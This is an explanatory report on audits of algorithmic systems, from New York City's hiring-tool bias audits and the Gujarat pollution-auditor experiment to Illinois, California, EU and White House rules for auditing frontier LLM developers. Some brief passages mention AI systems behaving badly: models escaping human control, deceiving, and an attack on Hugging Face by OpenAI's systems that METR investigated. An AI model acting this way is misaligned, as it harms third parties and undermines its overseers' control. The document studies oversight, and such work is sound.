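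In June 2020, during the protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to police. Campaigners had been citing the audit for two years by then, but nobody can say how much the companies were responding to it rather than to the protests.

### What New York requires

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which systems to audit and what to publish. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was intended to make audits routine by requiring employers to arrange them. It took effect in July 2023 and covers some of the software that employers use for hiring and promotion.

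An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city also left the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

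The required measurement can miss disparities in whose résumés get read. If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. In the example of the vacancy with 250 male and 150 female applicants, if 128 men and 72 women score above the median, the rates are 51 and 48 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.94, which is close to parity. But if the recruiter reads only the top 40 résumés, and those came from 30 men and 10 women, the ratio for getting read is 0.56, and the employer would not have to publish it.

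### Employers decide whether the law applies

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the audits in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and online profiles, as a determined job seeker might. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

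These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same résumé-ranking tool on the same kinds of applicants. The one that says it gives the score the most weight must publish an audit, but the other doesn't have to if it says its recruiters weigh the score and work experience equally, and an outsider can't check either statement.

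Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that when an audit is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

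Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, or draw the attention of the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. An employer that published nothing risked at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and only if someone complained and the city acted. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors in the companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. If they are right, the public reports make the tools on the market look better than they are.

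### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year gathering every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city kept no central list, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The law requires an audit every year, but for 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 successors from 2024.

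In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. The figure does show that some employers published unfavorable results.

Missing data make even the favorable results doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

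s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 20 applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women and it selected them, the ratio would be 1.08. By this method, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70 percent of the published ratios. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

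Other audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some of the same underlying results. Readers could not tell how many of the applicants, if any, had applied to the company that posted the report. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores did not measure anything about the tool.

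### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, waited for complaints. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, so they are unlikely to complain. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one.

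According to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Enforcement matters most in those cases. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI sells these audits, so it has an interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement.

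More inspections would help, but the scope rule would still make violations hard to prove. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website has to establish how much weight its recruiters give to a score, and the company holds the best evidence of that. A simpler rule would cover any tool that scores or filters applicants, whatever the employer says about its influence. Gerchick and colleagues also propose that employers file every audit with the regulator, which would keep them all on a public website where a missing report would be easy to notice.

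Local Law 144 has created a market for auditors and made public some information that did not exist before. That information does not show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates the companies and publishes a list of them, so a company can't quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to it, as it can in New York. A designated company can challenge the decision in court.

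The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and recommends changes unless the opinion is fully positive. The company then has a month to write a report on what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken. It must later publish both the audit report and its own report, though it may remove confidential information. New York's law does not require employers to respond to an audit.

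The first audit reports came out in late 2024, many of them from large accounting firms. These audits check a company against the duties in the Act, such as assessing risks to the public, handling complaints and explaining how its recommendations work. They are much broader than a bias audit. While the Act was still a proposal, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warned in *Outsider Oversight* that no auditor could examine an entire platform alone. They recommended narrower questions tied to existing law, such as whether an advertising system violates a particular rule against housing discrimination.

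A company's written promise to follow a recommendation is also weak evidence that its platform changed. The clearest penalty under the Act so far came in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, before any of the audits appeared, so the audits did not prompt it.

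The platforms choose and pay their auditors. The Act limits this conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result and by barring firms that have recently sold the platform certain other services. It also gives approved researchers the right to request data. Birhane and colleagues see these researchers as the closest thing in the Act to external auditors.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

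The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. State rules required many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it.

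The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the regulator made three changes:

- It assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- It paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- It sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

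Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

*Outsider Oversight* cites the experiment as evidence that the audited firm should not pay the auditor. The result supports that conclusion but does not isolate the effect of payment, because the regulator also changed how auditors were assigned and checked at the same time. An auditor with a fixed fee might still copy last year's figures if nobody repeated the measurements, so a government that adopted only the central fund should not expect the full effect.

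Studies of other industries support this. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and that emissions testing stations that also sell other services pass more cars that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. Rotating auditors would reduce that familiarity, but it would also lose what they had learned about the company, and the evidence on rotation is mixed.

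A bias audit of a hiring tool resembles a pollution reading in some ways, so a city could adapt the Gujarat system to it. The city would assign the auditor, pay from a fund that employers finance, and have a second team recalculate the impact ratios from the same applicant records. That would quickly expose random scores and missing applicants.

The comparison is weaker for broader questions. Gujarat had a legal limit and an instrument that should give two people similar readings. New York has no such limit, and there is no agreed way to measure an LLM's tendency to deceive, so a disagreement between two teams would not show that anyone had lied. Randomly assigning evaluators is also harder when only a few organizations have the skills and may depend mainly on the model's developer for access. Even if evaluators are unpaid, a developer that decides who gets access can favor a lenient one.

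### Which audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues compared academic audits with samples of work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and government agencies. They found that only some audits led to visible change and journalists' audits had the most impact. One investigation helped end the use of an algorithm that favored rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order stopping an algorithm's cuts to disability benefits. In Britain, after campaigns by the legal group Foxglove, the government dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications and another for setting school exam grades.

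In these cases the auditors named a particular system, said what should happen to it, and took the evidence to someone with the power to do it. Birhane and colleagues conclude that these choices usually matter more than the details of the measurement or whether the audit happens before or after release. Academic audits often end with the measurement. Many never mention a remedy, and few involve the people the system affects.

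This evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment. Birhane and colleagues looked at two of the most prominent newsrooms and six prominent campaign groups. These organizations are well known partly because some of their work succeeded, so the survey can't show what share of audits lead to change. Campaigners may also choose targets that are already in trouble. But the pattern fits what happened with *Gender Shades*, an academic audit that named its targets and reached the press.

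Audits that companies commission have a poorer record. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consulting firm ORCAA to conduct an audit but set the audit's limits. ORCAA reviewed documents about a single assessment and interviewed people inside and outside the company, but did not independently test HireVue's data or models. Readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report, and critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting it. HireVue stopped analyzing candidates' faces only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

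Another hiring company, pymetrics, allowed a more thorough audit. Academics examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results. This made the findings easier to check, but the auditors were not independent, because the company had paid for the study, helped frame the questions and supplied several of the paper's authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that many researchers signed an open letter objecting to the study being promoted as a "third-party audit".

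Internal audits can also get results. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, a case that became public in 2018. Internal auditors can report problems to the managers who have the power to cancel a product, before customers depend on it, but the public rarely learns how often those managers ignore them.

*Outsider Oversight* draws on a wider range of industries, including finance, medicine and food safety. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit is little better than a company's own review if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and need not act on the result. They recommend a public body to oversee auditors, a register of results, and accreditation. Auditors' training also matters. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about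 how to apply the health code. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent.

The evidence for publishing results is less clear. One study found that restaurants and other food businesses followed safety rules better when their inspection results were public, but other studies found no benefit. In some American cities, restaurant grades rose until diners could learn little from them, and inspectors spent time on grade disputes that they could have spent on worse hazards. New York's bias audits carry a similar risk, since an employer can satisfy the law with a good-looking number.

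Raji and colleagues also favor repeated audits. After Facebook said it would stop job and housing advertisements from discriminating against minority users, audits revealed that the discrimination was continuing.

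## What must LLM developers have audited, and by whom?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires LLM developers to have an outsider audit their models or safety practices. Illinois will require it from 2028. The EU imposes binding duties on developers but lets them do most of the checking themselves. Six companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, and members of Congress have proposed rules that would go further.

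### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to make frontier developers hire outside auditors. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each such company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

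The auditor checks whether the company complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

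The framework must describe how the company decides which abilities are dangerous, tests for them, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. Section 10 also requires a public report on each new model and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the Act's other rules, such as those on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

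The Illinois Act requires only a compliance audit, and the company writes most of the rules that the auditor applies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could suggest that the auditor tests the models. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing, before release, whether each model could help someone with biological weapons. If it tested only five of the six models it released, the auditor should report a deviation. But the Act only lists the topics that a framework must address and sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The developer could therefore set the danger threshold so high that no model could reach it, and still comply fully.

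Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to model weights or a right to run tests, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the biological weapons test would have to argue that it was reasonably necessary.

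The auditor's report must give an opinion on whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information from the copy, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so they may struggle to judge whether the redactions were justified. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

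Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". The Act clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but perhaps not one that earns most of its income from consulting for the developer.

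The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit at its second assurance level costs a minimum of about $1 million, so a company that skipped its first audit might save money, although it would attract bad publicity and the attorney general's attention.

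California and New York have similar laws on frontier developers, but neither requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that both laws only require companies to explain how they use third parties to assess risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader move from companies' own reports to independent verification.

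*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Illinois partly addresses this problem. If a federal law or guidance document requires audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, Illinois can let companies follow the federal rules instead.

### California regulates the auditors

California enacted two laws on AI audits on September 9, 2026. They regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

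SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving these auditors and procedures for suspending them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has the technical staff to assess AI risks and is free from control by the companies it assesses. These companies may pay the auditor at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The deadline is for publishing the criteria, so the first approvals may come later.

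*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The law explicitly states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy an AI system in California.

AB 1405 is stricter. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public register. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A researcher who independently tests a chatbot for bias would probably not need to register. It seems that a firm auditing a developer only to meet Illinois requirements would not need to either.

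The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains several rules on independence:

- Auditors may not evaluate a system or process that they helped to design or operate.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee until it is over.
- Auditors may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the auditee in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

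An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them start the day after the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient.

AB 1405 requires auditors to report what they could not assess, including any material gaps in their access. This helps readers tell whether an audit found no problem or did not test for one. The auditee receives the report, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

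To register, applicants submit their contact details, any accreditations they hold, a description of their services and the procedures they follow. Registration does not certify their skill, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse them. Licensed accountants also have to register, but they can meet many of the law's other requirements by following their profession's standards.

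### Virginia has ordered a study

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, requires the commission to study whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organizations. If the commission recommends one, it must also consider whether licensing these organizations is feasible. The law itself does not require audits or license auditors. The governor approved it on April 8, and it took effect on July 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The commission's report was due on November 1.

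HB 797 leaves the commission free to recommend against any framework, although Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the bill as directing the commission to recommend licensing legislation. A licensing bill may still follow. Kutner (2026) reports in *Delegate* that Cliff Hayes, a member of Virginia's House of Delegates, expects the state to regulate AI in 2027.

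### The EU relies mostly on self-assessment

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and for general-purpose models, such as the LLMs that many of those tools run on.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the Act uses a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside auditor. The résumé vendor would examine its own quality management system and technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. If the vendor later changed the tool substantially, it would have to repeat the assessment.

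Some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. A provider of remote biometric identification, for example, can use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonized standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products, which often require a notified body.

National authorities check a notified body's competence and independence before designating it. Under the Act's own procedure, these bodies can examine a system's documentation and data. They can also inspect the trained model, including its parameters, if every other reasonable way of checking conformity has proved insufficient. This right of access is clearer than the one Illinois gives its auditors, but it doesn't apply to hiring tools.

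After the July 2026 amendment, the duties apply from December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, give the companies that build on them information about capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models released before that date, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

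Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but the Act does not require outsiders to do the testing. These developers must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

The Code of Practice goes further, requiring companies that sign it to have qualified, independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks. A company can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to one that has already met the Code's conditions. A company that searched early and found no qualified evaluator can also skip it, but must then count the missing evidence as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

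Under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. The full results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

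Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or its source code. It could therefore order something close to a model audit without relying on an auditor the developer chose.

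### Promises to the White House

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that its title uses "super intelligence" because President Trump prefers that name for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States is sticking to self-regulation.

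The original accord had no deadlines. On December 3 the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
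| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards the auditors might apply. This could help if the auditors can criticize weak standards before the companies adopt them. It could also mean that an auditor signs a contract without knowing what the audit will cover.

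Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that auditors have no deadline to finish. The list of deadlines also doesn't specify what auditors may see, who counts as independent or whether anyone will publish the findings. Anthropic might argue that its arrangement with METR already satisfies the pledge, and OpenAI might argue the same about its four embedded assessors.

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could make the pledges more meaningful if it asked for the audit reports and could publish them.

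### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed any of the main frontier AI bills by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit duty could remain in force.

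- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

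Government evaluators would not depend on developers for business, so they would have one less reason to be lenient. But the government would have to compete with developers to hire them.

In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which relied on private auditors. The software company Airia reports that it would have required large developers to undergo audits by independent verification organizations twice a year.

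### Which levels do the rules reach?

None of these regimes requires outside audits of the developer, the model and the products built on it.

| Regime | Governance | Model | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Outside audit against the developer's own framework | Review of the developer's tests, with no explicit right to run new ones | Not covered |
| California laws, from 2028 and 2029 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | Same | Same |
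| EU rules for general-purpose models, in force | Records that the Commission can demand | Developer's own tests, plus outside tests under the voluntary Code | Not covered |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Provider's quality management | Only as part of the system | Self-assessment for hiring tools, outside assessment for some other systems |
| White House accord, voluntary | External auditor, scope not specified | Same | Not specified |

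Nobody outside the LLM's developer would have to test the model for hiring bias before a vendor built the résumé-ranking tool on it. The Illinois auditor would examine how the developer manages catastrophic risks, which do not include discrimination. In Europe, the vendor would assess its own tool. In New York City, an employer that relied heavily on the tool would need a bias audit under Local Law 144, but that audit would not examine the LLM separately.

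A regulator could require outside bias tests for a short list of LLM uses that are already common and cheap to test, and make developers share the results with vendors. Hiring is one such use, because the paired tests that auditors use to detect bias are cheap. It would be unreasonable to demand a bias audit for every possible use.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to meet the Illinois requirements at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the institutional independence the Act requires.

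Mixed teams are one way to provide the necessary expertise. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could bring in AI researchers. California likewise requires only that a team collectively have the necessary skills. Latham & Watkins suggest that firms auditing cybersecurity or other algorithms might also gain enough expertise by 2028.

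The number of people needed may be manageable. METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research took about 27.5 person-weeks. Six such assessments would take 165 person-weeks, less than four years of work for one person. A full safety audit would take far more, since METR investigated only one question. Even so, finding auditors with rare skills and no ties to the developers is likely to be harder than finding enough staff.

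METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems used about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The credits paid for testing and gave METR no stake in the company, but few nonprofits could easily replace them. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and related models may miss the same faults. The investigation would score lower under Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades for independence because it used a related model, regardless of who paid.

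Accreditation could help companies identify competent auditors, but the three regimes handle it differently. Illinois leaves the developer to choose an auditor that meets the Act's requirements. California will register auditors without testing their skills, and will also keep a more selective list of verification organizations. The EU checks notified bodies before they can assess systems, but most high-risk systems don't need to be assessed by one.

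Strict entry rules could also make the shortage worse. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the register would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law allows the state to recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could exclude small research groups. A regulator could instead keep entry cheap and repeat a sample of each auditor's work, as Gujarat's did. Repeating the work would also test whether auditors are careful after they qualify.

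### Can anyone audit without agreed standards?

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but they cover how to gather evidence and report on it, not how to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that AI evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

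Companies can already get certified against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The Transparency Coalition overlooks this standard when it calls the US standards institute's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework the only generally recognized framework of its kind. Both deal mainly with how an organization manages AI, and neither limits how dangerous a model may be.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have gone further by having a new state commission write two sets of standards for auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The minimum set would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced set would have reflected emerging best practices. The final law instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

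Auditors can already check many of the claims that Illinois covers, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or whether the right person approved a release, so waiting for complete standards would be a mistake. The missing standards matter much more for claims that a model is safe. An auditor who reports that a developer followed its framework should therefore say that this is not a finding about the model's safety.

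### Should passing an audit protect a company in court?

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill offered legal protection to developers whose models were certified. If one of these models injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise.

This would have given developers a strong reason to seek audits that the law did not require. But it would also have rewarded them for choosing the most lenient certifier, and careless audits would have harmed people who had no part in choosing the auditor. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but not conclusive. A developer can still benefit from a thorough audit, and the injured person can argue that the auditor tested the wrong version or saw too little.

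The auditor's own liability has received less attention. Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. However, the risk to reputation deters careless audits only if outsiders eventually discover the mistakes. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its false accounts, but a developer with poor safety practices might go years without a disaster, and redactions could hide the evidence.

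The Illinois Act penalizes developers but not negligent auditors. California can remove a negligent auditor from its register. A state could also require auditors to give regulators their full reports and working papers in confidence, so that regulators could check the work before a disaster occurred.
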